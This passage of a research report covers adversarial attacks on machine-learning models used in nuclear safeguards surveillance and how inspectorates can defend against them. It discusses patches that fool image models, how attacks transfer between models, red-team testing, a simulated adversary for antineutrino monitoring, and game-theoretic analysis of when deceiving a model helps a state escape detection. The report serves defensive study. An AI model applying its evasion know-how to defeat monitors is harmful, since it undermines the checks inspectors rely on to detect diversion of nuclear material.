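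Some defences seem strong only because they interfere with the attacker's calculations. For example, if a defence makes a model's gradients useless, attacks that rely on them fail even though changes to the input that would fool the model still exist. According to RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation step at run time often have this flaw, except for methods with a proof of robustness, such as randomised smoothing.

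Screening also produces false alarms. If a screen wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary pictures, a camera that takes one every five minutes will produce about 1,050 false alarms a year. For signed footage, checking them is a lot of work to detect file changes that the signature should already reveal. A printed patch might not trigger the screen at all, because the picture of it is an ordinary photograph of a real object. Screening makes more sense for images that arrive without a signature, where a simple check can catch a careless forger.

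Wendt compares the situation to the early years of spam filtering and computer security, when attackers also stayed ahead. He expects defenders to end up with a set of partial protections and no single solution.

### Other sensors and other models

Inspectors can also assume that the model will sometimes fail and add a second way of detecting the same events. Suppose an attack leaves a camera model with a 20% chance of flagging an event, and a radiation detector has an independent 80% chance of registering it. The chance that at least one of them detects the event is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2, or 84%. Nearly all of that comes from the detector, which the visual attack doesn't affect. The inspectorate has to buy, authenticate and maintain the detector, and the operator has to accept it in the plant. As with falsified sensor readings, the benefit depends on whether the state can alter both sources together.

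A second model is cheaper because it can use the same footage. The IAEA plans to add Euratom's tool to its own review program, which would give it two ways of detecting objects. If each misses 5% of ordinary relevant events and the misses are independent, both will miss only 0.25% of them. However, an attack designed to fool one model can also fool another, so the misses won't be independent if a state causes them.

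Musso and colleagues found that attacks on DINOv2 succeeded 56% of the time when they were developed on the same pretrained network, and at most 10% of the time when they were developed on a different one. So if a state misleads the first model, a second model might still catch 44% of the events if it uses the same network, and at least 90% if it uses a different one. Those figures come from edited files and from an attacker who was not aiming at both models. A state that knew about both would attack both, and better transfer methods would help it.

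An inspectorate should therefore choose a second model that fails differently from the first, even if it is slightly less accurate. For example, a model that tracks movement between successive pictures may fail in different circumstances from one that recognises the shape of a cask. Using both models means more review, because a person has to look at an event if either one flags it.

### Rechecking what the model discarded

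Reviewers can also check a random sample of the events that the model did not flag. In the Joint Research Centre's comparison, the events for focused review fell from 700 to 11, leaving 689 unflagged. Suppose a reviewer opens a random 10% of those, or 69 events. The table gives the chance of finding at least one event that the model wrongly discarded, depending on how often the reviewer recognises such an event on seeing it.

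| Wrongly discarded events | Reviewer always recognises them | Recognises 90% | Recognises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| Five in the same period | 41% | 38% | 23% |
| One in each of ten periods | 65% | 61% | 40% |

A reviewer who opens an event may not recognise the deception. A patch that confuses a model may look bizarre to a person, in which case the first column is about right. But if the state has staged the scene to look like routine maintenance, the reviewer may see nothing wrong.

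The last row would also take five years, because it needs ten periods of six months, the length of the comparison. The IAEA wants to detect the diversion of some materials within a month. Rechecking is a weak defence when there is only one event to find. In the earlier example, an attack cut the share of events that the model flagged to 20%. Rechecking 10% of the discarded events would raise the chance of detection only to about 27%. To have a 90% chance of finding a single event that the model had wrongly discarded, the reviewer would have to open 90% of the discarded events, or about 620. If there were five such events, opening 37% would give the same chance of finding at least one.

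Rechecking discarded events is much more useful against a state that needs to hide many events, since each one is another chance of discovery. It also works against methods that nobody has thought of yet. The state can study the model for years and find an input that the model always misjudges, but it can't know which discarded events a person will review, as long as inspectors draw the sample secretly and after the fact, as they do with containers.

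The reviewer would open 80 events instead of 11, so the workload would fall by 89% instead of 98%. The extra work seems reasonable. An inspectorate could also open more of the events that scored just below the model's threshold or happened when another instrument registered something. It should keep part of the sample completely random, because a successful attack may push the score far below the threshold.

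If the reviewer finds nothing relevant among the 69 sampled events, up to 27 of the 689 could still be relevant, at 95% confidence. Results from many periods and cameras would narrow that range for ordinary mistakes, but they would be a poor guide to how the model would perform against a state's first attempt to deceive it.

### Attacking the tool on purpose

To learn how well these defences work, an inspectorate has to ask people to attack the tool, because routine footage alone isn't enough. How useful the results are depends largely on how those people carry out the attacks.

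A team separate from the tool's developers should play the attacker. Developers tend to test for the problems they already thought of, and they have little reason to continue once their defence has passed. The team should start from a written threat model that includes what counts as success. Running the test twice would be useful, once with full access to the model and once with only what a state could find in public. The difference between the results would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

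The team should know about every defence and be free to design attacks around it. Standard attack software is a good start. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, has become the usual benchmark for image models. RobustBench also invites attacks made for a particular defence, partly because designers could tune their models to AutoAttack. Sandia's *Safeguards-Informed Hybrid Imagery Dataset* (2021) set out to provide images of uranium containers together with adversarial examples. Laboratories can use such a collection to compare models on the same images, but it can't replace an adaptive test, because its examples stay the same when a new defence appears.

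For surveillance, the team also needs physical trials, using real objects and the inspectorate's own type of camera, since much of the published evidence comes from edited files. Running them in a mock-up or a training facility would avoid disturbing a working plant. The team should include some harmless changes, such as different lighting or a freshly painted container. If the model misses the container in those trials too, the problem is ordinary unreliability, which a defence against patches won't fix.

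Results should give the share of relevant events missed at a fixed false alarm rate. Accuracy alone can obscure misses, the more important error, because it counts them together with false alarms. On a test with 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant events, a model with 75% accuracy might miss 50 relevant events and raise no false alarms, or miss none and raise 50. The false alarm rate must be fixed because a designer can make almost any model miss fewer events by lowering its alarm threshold. A defence that doubles detection under attack achieves little if reviewers must open five times as many events.

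The report should also give the result for each kind of attack and not only an average, since a state would use the attack that works best. Even if the tool catches the event in all 30 trials of one kind, its miss rate for that kind could still be as high as about 10%, or higher against a state that searches for the cases it misses. RAND, an American research institute, similarly warns that the success rates in its own attack experiments depend on the particular model and attack, and that its researchers tried only a few of the many possible combinations.

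Another useful measure is how long the attackers needed. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, people tried to find inputs that a text classifier misjudged. Adversarial training increased the time they needed to find one from 20 to 44 minutes, or from 13 to 26 minutes with software to help. An inspectorate could report how long attackers needed to mislead its own tools, along with the equipment and knowledge they used. A defence that takes an expert an extra week to defeat would not deter a state with years to prepare.

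Testing every model this way would be impractical where inspectors train a separate one for each camera and each area in its view. They could instead test the shared pretrained network thoroughly and then attack a random selection of the finished models. They would need to repeat at least part of the test after changing the network, the threshold or the screening method, because old results may no longer apply.

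### A simulated opponent for reactor monitoring

Human teams can try only a limited number of diversions, so researchers at Georgia Tech built a software opponent. They studied antineutrino monitoring, a proposed way to check what is inside a reactor without opening it. Splitting a uranium or plutonium nucleus leaves unstable fragments, whose decay releases about six antineutrinos on average. Antineutrinos pass through almost everything, but a detector near the reactor can register a few of them. Uranium and plutonium produce different numbers of antineutrinos at different energies, so a core with plutonium missing should give a slightly different signal.

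In *Machine Learning Methods for Antineutrino-Based Safeguards*, Dunbrack and Cullen (2021) described antineutrino detectors as potentially independent and tamper-proof. They tried to use machine learning to detect the removal of one significant quantity of plutonium from a simulated small fast reactor.

Like the models in Sandia's enrichment study, these models did badly on diversions that were not in their training data. In early results from Dunbrack (2023), *Evaluating Antineutrino-Based Safeguards using the RETINA System*, a model trained on the removal of one fuel assembly detected it 2.3% of the time, and a model that had not seen that case detected it 1.4% of the time. For two assemblies, the figures were 0.27% and less than 0.01%. Dunbrack's slides don't give a false alarm rate, and all these detection rates are far too low for practical use. The lower rates for unfamiliar diversions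 explain why he wanted a different way to choose training examples, since no computer can simulate every possible diversion.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Antineutrino-Based Nuclear Reactor Safeguards* (Dunbrack, 2024) trains two programs against each other. The adversary chooses a diversion, and a simulation calculates how it would change the reactor's fuel and antineutrino signal. A classifier's task is to distinguish the result from the declared reactor, and the protagonist adjusts how that classifier learns. The two programs take turns training, each against a fixed version of the other. The game is zero-sum, like the inspection games of the 1980s.

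The scoring followed safeguards practice. The classifier could raise false alarms in at most 5% of honest cases, and its target was a detection probability based on the IAEA's levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. The target was higher for diversions that needed little technology and lower for those that other safeguards would probably reveal. Varying the target kept the adversary from focusing on schemes a state would be unlikely to choose.

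After this training, the classifiers were only "semi-robust", detecting some of the simulated diversions well and others poorly, and they did worse than conventional statistical tests. Models that Dunbrack trained for particular diversions suggested that the general ones could still improve, so the result doesn't rule out the approach. His software also used a perceptron, a very simple model that adds up weighted inputs much as the linear image model does. A larger network might do better, or it might just give the adversary more to exploit.

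How machine learning compares with statistical tests depends on what information each test uses. A likelihood-ratio test compares the signal with both the declared core and a specific diverted one, so in a simulation it can use information that a real inspector would lack. A chi-square test needs only the declared core and checks whether the signal differs from it by more than chance would explain. Machine learning would be worthwhile for an inspectorate only if it beat this kind of test against the same adversary and at the same false alarm rate.

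This test is harder than most in safeguards research because the simulated opponent searches for the classifier's weak points instead of presenting a fixed list of diversions. But the opponent is limited to the options its programmers gave it, and its search may miss the best one. The lowest detection rate it finds is therefore an optimistic estimate of the true worst case. In *Establishing Antineutrino-based Safeguards Using the State-level Concept*, Dunbrack concluded that antineutrino monitoring would work best as a complement to other safeguards, whatever the reactor design.

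## Whether deceiving a model would help a state escape detection

Misleading a model helps a state only if the violation also gets past all the inspectors' other checks. The state also has to decide whether the likely gain is worth the risk of being caught. Game theorists working on safeguards quantified that decision long before inspectors used machine learning.

### When a violation pays

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes the choice as a game between an inspector and a state. A state that complies gets 0. A state that violates its agreement gains d if nobody detects the violation and loses b if inspectors do. If p is the detection probability, a violation is worth on average

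(1 − p) × d − p × b

The state has no reason to violate the agreement if this is zero or less, which means

p ≥ d/(b + d)

If the gain is three times the loss, inspectors need a detection probability of 75% to deter the state. Of the three levels in the IAEA's glossary, 20% is enough only if the loss is at least four times the gain, while 90% is enough even if the gain is nine times the loss.

In the same game, the inspectorate's main purpose is to deter violations, so it loses something even when it catches one, though less than when it misses one. Officials have often objected that such games treat a state that has ratified an agreement as a possible cheat. Avenhaus replies that showing compliance is a state's best choice requires working out what the state would get from violating the agreement.

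The weak point is that d and b are political quantities that nobody can measure. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, point out that no single detection probability can suit several states with different incentives. When IAEA administrators tried to set one anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Although d and b determine how much inspection is enough, inspectors often don't need to know them to use their resources well. In many of the games that Avenhaus and Krieger solved, the best inspection plan against a state that violates the agreement is also a good plan for a state that the same inspections deter.

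### Announcing the plan

False alarms complicate the game because they hurt honest states. Let α be the chance of a false alarm and f its cost to the state. Compliance then costs fα on average, and the detection probability needed for deterrence rises to

(d + fα)/(b + d)

False alarms harm the inspectorate too, so if the state always complied, the inspectorate would do better not to verify at all. But then the state could safely cheat. If the inspectorate decides in secret whether to verify, the only stable outcome is therefore that the state sometimes violates the agreement.

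The inspectorate can solve the problem through inspector leadership, which means announcing its procedure in advance and committing to it before the state responds. According to *Decision procedures for safeguards systems*, the state then complies with certainty, whereas without an announcement it violates the agreement with positive probability. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, treats material accounting and the checking of reported data as games in which the state can manipulate the data, and concludes that leadership applies naturally to inspection. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the idea to checks repeated over time and notes that several international safeguards systems already work this way.

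The inspectorate should announce the lowest false alarm rate that still deters. Suppose d is 4, b is 1 and f is 0.5, and that a diversion shifts a test statistic by three standard errors. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of about 80%. The test detects the diversion 75% of the time with a false alarm rate of 1%, and 91% of the time with a rate of 5%. The lowest rate that deters, and so the best choice, is about 1.6%.

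An inspector can announce a plan without announcing dates. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) imagines an inspector who decides whether to inspect in each period by using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the state can verify. By his formulas, an inspector with one inspection for two periods should use it in the first with a probability of one third, if the state would gain as much from an undetected violation as it would lose from being caught. If the inspector's loss from a caught violation is also half the loss from a missed one, then without a commitment the state violates the agreement in the first period with a probability of two thirds. If the inspector commits to the same one-third probability of inspecting, the state complies in the first period, and the inspector's expected loss falls by half.

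But the state still cheats in the second period if it has seen the inspector use up the only inspection. It is deterred only while it believes that another check may come. Remote review can help maintain that belief, because an operator can count visits to its plant but can't tell whether somebody in Luxembourg has opened a particular clip. Von Stengel's inspector also inspects with the same probability however many violations have already succeeded, so an inspector can follow the plan without knowing what has been missed.

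Leadership depends on the inspectorate keeping its word even when nothing seems wrong. If a model flags very little and the random review of discarded footage finds nothing for years, cutting that review will look like an easy saving. But the review is the check a state has most reason to fear if it has deceived the model.

### What the model adds to the other checks

In an invented example, three layers of inspection could each detect a violation. A model has a 50% chance of flagging it, a person reviewing the footage has a 60% chance of noticing it, and an inspection at the plant has a 70% chance of revealing it. If the layers are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%, so the chance of detection is 94%. If the state deceives the model completely, the other two layers still give an 88% chance of detection.

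Deceiving the model does more harm if the reviewer sees only what the model flags, because the reviewer then misses the event too. Only the inspection is left, with its 70% chance of detection. This arrangement is also weaker when nobody deceives the model, because the footage leads to detection only if the model flags the event and the reviewer then recognises it, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The last column of the table gives the largest gain that each detection probability deters, as a multiple of the loss b.

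| What the reviewer sees | Model | Detection probability | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the footage | Working | 94% | 15.7 |
| All the footage | Deceived | 88% | 7.3 |
| Only what the model flags | Working | 79% | 3.8 |
| Only what the model flags | Deceived | 70% | 2.3 |

In this example, letting the model filter the footage lowers the chance of detection by 15 percentage points, and deceiving the model lowers it by another 9. The comparison assumes that the reviewer is equally alert when watching all the footage and when watching only what the model selects. This assumption favours full review, since people who watch everything get tired.

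Deceiving the model changes a state's decision only if the detection probability needed to deter it lies between the probabilities with and without deception. A state whose gain from cheating is three times its loss if caught is deterred only by a detection probability of at least 75%. Under the filtering arrangement, it complies when the model works (79%) and cheats when it can deceive the model (70%). If a person reviews everything, it complies either way. A state whose gain is 20 times its loss would cheat under both arrangements, whether or not it could deceive the model.

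The layers may also depend on each other in less obvious ways. A reviewer who knows that the model found nothing may look less carefully. *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, a Sandia study by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, examines how a model's mistakes affect people who do visual work for safeguards. Inspections can depend on the model too. Suppose the 0.7 detection probability applies only when a flag has directed inspectors to a location, and drops to 0.4 otherwise. Under the filtering arrangement, a state that deceived the model would then face a detection probability of 0.4. An inspectorate can prevent this by choosing at least some of its visits and measurements without reference to the model.

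Inspectors may also notice the trick itself. Under the filtering arrangement, the model and the reviewer together detect an undisguised violation 30% of the time. If inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing the trick, perhaps during a visit, the total chance of detection is 1 − 0.7 × 0.3, or 79% again, so the state gains nothing. More generally, a trick helps the state only if inspectors are less likely to notice it than the disabled layer was to detect the violation.

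### Detection that comes too late

Deceiving a model may only delay detection, because the yearly physical inventory could still reveal the loss. Avenhaus and Krieger analyse a game in which that inventory always detects a violation, and an inspectorate can make one earlier check at any of three points in the year. In the game, the state gains more the longer detection takes. The table applies their formula to a year divided into quarters, assuming both sides play as well as they can.

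| Chance that the earlier check misses a violation | Average time to detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 months |
| 20% | 6.2 months |
| 80% | 10.2 months |
| 100% | 12 months |

An ordinary miss rate of 20% gives the state less than an extra month, but a trick that raises the rate to 80% nearly doubles the time it has. These figures assume the inspectorate knows the miss rate and chooses its inspection dates accordingly. If the inspectorate believed the check still worked, the state could gain even more time.

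Deterring a state that values every extra month would then require a larger penalty. Some violations, however, must be detected by a deadline. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models agreements with a critical time, after which detection no longer meets the agreement's objectives. The IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium is such a limit. None of the average times in the table meets that goal, so inspectors would need more frequent checks even with a perfect model.

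### The dispute over realistic attackers

Some researchers who work on safeguards and national security want inspectorates to prepare now for attacks on their models. Farley and Katinas wrote their report on pictures of uranium cylinders partly to warn the IAEA of what they called a "real threat". In *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer argues that national-security analysis differs from most uses of machine learning because somebody is always trying to defeat it with data made for that purpose, and that this is hard to prevent. *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* describes an intruder who alters remotely transmitted safeguards data before it reaches the models that sort it, an attack that digital signatures already guard against.

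Many computer-security researchers are sceptical that deceiving a model would help, because real adversaries usually have an easier option. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) discuss stickers that researchers had designed to make a model misread a stop sign. A vandal could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Gilmer and his colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to change the model's input in a way that people couldn't see, and found no compelling case.

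Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then studied phishing, in which criminals imitate a trusted site to steal passwords. A security company's phishing detector had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in one month. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and when the researchers looked closely at a few of the rest, they found tricks that criminals had used for decades. In a contest to evade a similar detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still calls gradient-based attacks impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because an outsider has neither the model nor any way to query it.

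Other work suggests that published success rates exaggerate the danger. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that such attacks worked less well on real cloud services. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases and finds that academics staged some of them without malice, which leaves it unclear who would want to carry out such an attack.

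The sceptics' evidence is mostly about criminals, who can move on to an easier victim. An inspected state has one inspectorate to deceive, a large budget and years to prepare. The absence of recorded incidents is also weak evidence about states, because a successful deception would not appear in a public database. Apruzzese and his colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

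In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND considered an adversary more like an inspected state. They imagined a country hiding a valuable military asset from an opponent whose analysts look only at what the software detects. They first tested how much the attacker needs to know, using a simple image model that was 73% accurate. An attacker with complete knowledge reduced the accuracy to 8%, and one that had to collect its own data and guessed the model's design wrongly still reduced it to 18%. Even so, the researchers concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies, because they are hard to carry out in the physical world, other ways of hiding objects are often cheaper and more effective, and an opponent can combine several sensors.

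These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Sceptics doubt that adversaries will bother to calculate a perturbation, but their own examples show models failing against simple tricks and unfamiliar inputs. Gilmer and his colleagues give the example of a person trying to pass a guarded checkpoint that uses face recognition. That person would prefer a good disguise to patterned glasses because the disguise also deceives the guard. The outer structure around Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour was that sort of disguise. Like the teams in the phishing contest, an operator can draw on subject expertise, in its case knowledge of its own plant, without knowing much about machine learning.

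Protection against invisible changes to image files therefore deserves less of an inspectorate's money than tests with unfamiliar scenes, ordinary obstructions and staged activity. The warning from Farley and Katinas still matters for timing, because independent review costs little to arrange while a system is being designed but becomes expensive once the inspectorate has cut the staff who would do it.

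### Refusing access and building elsewhere

Instead of deceiving a model, a state that wants to avoid detection can falsify its accounts, refuse inspectors access, or work at a site it never declared. Inspectors have well-developed statistical tests for falsified accounts. The table compares the other two options with deceiving a model, from the inspectors' point of view.

| | Cost to the state | Risk of discovery | Deniability |
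|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a model at a declared plant | Preparation, and silence from the staff involved | Uncertain, since seals, measurements and visits continue | High if the scene looks like ordinary work, low if it contains something made to mislead software |
| Refusing access | Little technical effort but possibly a high political price | Inspectors know of the refusal at once | None for the refusal itself, but the state can give other reasons for it and deny hiding anything |
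| Using an undeclared site | Construction, equipment and a supply of material | Lasts as long as the site or its traces exist | The state can deny the site's purpose until inspectors get samples or records |

A state that refuses inspectors access alerts them but also deprives them of evidence. At Isfahan in 2026, for example, the IAEA had to rely on satellite images. If the state deceives a model instead, inspectors keep their access but don't know they have a reason to use it.

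An undeclared site has no safeguards cameras to deceive, so even a perfect surveillance model would not help inspectors detect it. Denial can also last a long time, as in Syria, where the case stayed open until after a change of government.

A state could combine these methods. For example, an undeclared plant needs nuclear material, and if that material comes from a declared plant, inspectors may detect its removal there. Improving a model that monitors one route may also push a violator towards another, which is why the IAEA evaluates all the routes in a country together. The detection probability for a single camera is of little use in judging how attractive the other routes are.

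### What a discovered deception would prove

Gilmer and his colleagues note that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may keep working longer. In safeguards, deniability depends mostly on whether whatever misled the model has an ordinary explanation. A model's miss alone, like those of Sandia's Limbo models, does not show that the state meant to deceive it.

Inspectors can weigh a finding by estimating how much more likely it would be at a dishonest plant than at an honest one. Suppose they initially think there is a 1% chance that an operator is hiding something. They then discover that a broken lamp made the model miss a cask, which they would expect to happen at 30% of dishonest plants and 20% of honest ones. The probability rises only to about 1.5%. If they instead find a printed pattern that reliably makes their own model fail, and judge this a hundred times more likely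 at a dishonest plant, the probability rises to about 50%.

These likelihoods are invented, and in practice inspectors would disagree about them. A single employee or an outsider who wanted to embarrass the operator could also have placed the pattern. Inspectors would have a stronger case against the state if the pattern appeared only when material moved, if it appeared in front of several cameras, or if someone removed it before inspectors visited.

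Evidence that someone meant to deceive the model doesn't show what they wanted to hide. To find out, inspectors would have to measure the material again and review the old footage without relying on the model. Because the camera has digitally signed the footage, the state can't later claim that someone faked it, and the inspectorate can re-examine it years afterwards with better software.

Exposure could also increase the penalty, since a state would find it hard to present a deliberate deception as an accounting mistake. In the example where the gain was three times the loss, deceiving the model lowered the detection probability to 70%, below the 75% needed for deterrence. If the deception made the loss 50% larger whenever inspectors caught the violation, the required probability would fall to 3/(1.5 + 3), or about 67%, and the state would be deterred. This effect depends on the state expecting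 inspectors to recognise the deception and other governments to respond to it, and neither is certain.

### False alarms as an aim

A state may prefer to make the model raise too many alarms. Zhang and his colleagues call this deception by decoys, as opposed to stealth. It wastes the time of the people who check detections, until they are forced to ignore the software. Zhang's team left the feasibility of decoys for later research, so its reassuring conclusion about hidden objects doesn't cover them.

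The announced test from the earlier example shows how false alarms can protect a violator. It had an alarm threshold of about 2.15 standard errors and detected a diversion 80% of the time, just enough to deter. If false alarms led the inspectorate to raise the threshold to 3, the detection probability would fall to 50%. The state would have made its diversion harder to detect without finding any input that the test misclassifies.

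Deliberately triggering false alarms is easy to deny, because an operator may have good reasons for moving equipment or changing the lighting, and harmless activity breaks no rule. Standard inspection games assume that a false alarm harms the state, but a state that wants to wear out its inspectors may welcome one. However, each alarm also draws attention to the plant and may bring a visit, which is awkward for an operator with something to hide.

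An inspectorate can investigate a sudden rise in alarms and compare it with alarm rates at similar plants. It can often retrain the model to ignore whatever caused the rise. Zhang and his colleagues say that protecting a model against one specific example is often trivial once the attack is detected, and that the side that reacts faster gains the advantage. In safeguards, the long validation that follows retraining would slow the inspectorate down. A model retrained to ignore a harmless activity may also ignore a diversion that looks like it. Until the new model is ready, the inspectorate would do better to add reviewers for that plant than to raise the alarm threshold.

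A state could use the same false alarms to argue publicly that the tool is unreliable and that any accusation based on it is worthless. This argument would have some force if the model's score were the only evidence. It would have much less if a person had examined the signed footage and inspectors had measured the material, because that evidence would stand even if the model were unreliable.
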